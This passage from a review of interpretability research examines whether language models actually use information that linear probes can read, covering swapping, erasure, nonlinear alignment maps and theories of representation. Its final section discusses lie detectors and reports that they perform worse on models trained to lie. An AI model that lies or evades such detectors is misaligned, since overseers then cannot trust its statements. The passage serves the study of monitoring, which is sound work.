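Random damage would rarely make the model answer with the predicted month. The paper uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn which directions to swap so that the model gives the predicted answers. The starting month and the number of months could be swapped separately just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, and the result could be swapped just after it, so this network appears to do a major part of the calculation.

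*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) swapped only the part of the model's state where a probe can read weekdays or months as points on a circle. It replaced the rest of the state with its average, so that other copies of the information could not determine the answer. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as well as swapping the entire state.

Swapping can also mislead, as Jiang notes in discussing work by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first coordinate holds a concept, but later layers read only the second coordinate, which is normally zero. The states for the two values of the concept are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Swapping their components along the direction (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, so the output may change as predicted, although the model never uses the concept.

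### When readable information appears unused

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. At layer 1, a linear probe recovered the day of the year with an R² of 0.981. Erasing the subspace the probe read lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, no more than erasing a random one. They then searched for a four-dimensional subspace whose removal would damage the answers, and erasing it lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. This subspace was almost perpendicular to the probe's, but two small subspaces usually are in 2,304 dimensions.

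The model must use the dates somehow to count the days between them. After the first erasure, the states still contained the names of the months, and later layers could work out the dates again from those. The first erasure therefore shows only that the model doesn't need this linear code at layer 1. Fadnavis and colleagues also report that erasing four directions found by two standard linear erasure methods had no effect.

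The second erasure is harder to interpret, because a search for the most damaging subspace should easily find one that does more damage than random ones, even if it has little to do with dates. Some evidence does link the subspace to dates, since the drop in accuracy was 12.6 times the average drop on 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar. But the features most aligned with the subspace at that layer responded to forms of "to be" instead of dates. The loss on the right answer also rose by 69, whereas guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5 per token. The erasure may therefore have stopped the model from processing the question properly.

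Sharma and colleagues studied transformers that had to close each bracket with the right type. Erasing the depth direction did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. But when they stopped a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. Blocking the matching connection isn't equivalent to erasing depth, because it also hides which type of bracket the model has to match. Further tests showed that the depth and distance directions help direct the attention, so the model does appear to use them. Jiang's transformer depended heavily on depth, but its task was to output the depth.

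In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without this instruction. The truth probes' outputs also shifted towards "true", but erasing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona therefore seems to change the answers mostly through something other than the directions these probes read. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes. Truth could also have remained decodable after the erasure, as it did in Jiang's experiments.

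Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced how a probe's score arises inside Gemma-2-2B. They approximated the feed-forward networks with sparse features, then identified the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the model's next token. Removing each group had these effects:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
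|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those for the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those for the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those for both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output. But they chose the features that represent the concept partly because those features did not contribute to the next token, so removing them was unlikely to change that token, and it rarely did. The shared features, which do both, matter more for whether the model uses the concept. Removing them lowered both probe scores the most and often changed the output. A model may also use a toxicity signal several tokens later, which a test on the next token would miss.

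### Fitting power in tests of use

DAS learns which part of a hidden state to swap, so it can succeed through its own capacity to fit the data, as a probe can. Researchers usually restrict it to rotations of the hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies DAS without this restriction.

The method is part of causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. An alignment map converts the hidden state into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers swap a variable's coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into a hidden state, and let the network continue. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

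Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs have different hidden states at every layer
- some state at every layer can produce each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's order of steps

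The result is similar to a lookup table's ability to predict any label from hidden states. Every state identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can treat each combination of swapped parts separately and send it to a state that produces the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation.

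Controls for probes help here too. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear map failed, so it had learned something about particular names. For the 410-million-parameter model, interchange accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

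Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma because a linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, while a powerful one can match almost anything. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

### What "represents" should require

Philosophers disagree about whether use is necessary for representation. On informational theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that probes are relevant to these theories because a successful probe shows that the activations carry the information. But a hidden state carries information about almost everything in the prompt, so this standard is very easy to meet.

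Harding proposed three conditions in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* sets out:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about a property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Probes can test the first condition, and erasure or swapping can test the second. Testing the third requires deciding what the state is supposed to stand for. For example, the city probe ranked false negations above true ones. The model made an error if its state stood for truth, but if the state stood for the association between a city and a country, it was correct and the researchers had mislabeled it.

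*Representation in large language models* rejects the third condition, concluding that a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success within a task. Association between cities and countries could work this way, since it would give the right answer on every plain city statement.

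*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who emphasises the "consumers" of a representation, the later processes that use its content. On this view, researchers need to trace which parts of a model read a state and what they do with it. The paper accepts that the looser engineering sense of "representation" is useful, but argues that a serious theory must explain why a state is about one thing rather than everything that correlates with it.

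Someone building a lie detector can reply that a detector needs only a signal that generalises, even if the model doesn't use it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers some support for this view, because its single probe worked on every kind of honesty data.

The reply is sound, but it requires evidence that the signal generalises to the lies that matter. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that the detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models. But the detectors performed worse on models trained to lie, so the researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

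Evidence that a model uses what a probe reads could help predict where a detector will keep working. If a model has to rely on a certain state to lie, it cannot easily lie without producing that state. This evidence is missing for Ghosh's truth probes, because the models' answers changed almost as much with the probes' directions removed as with them intact.
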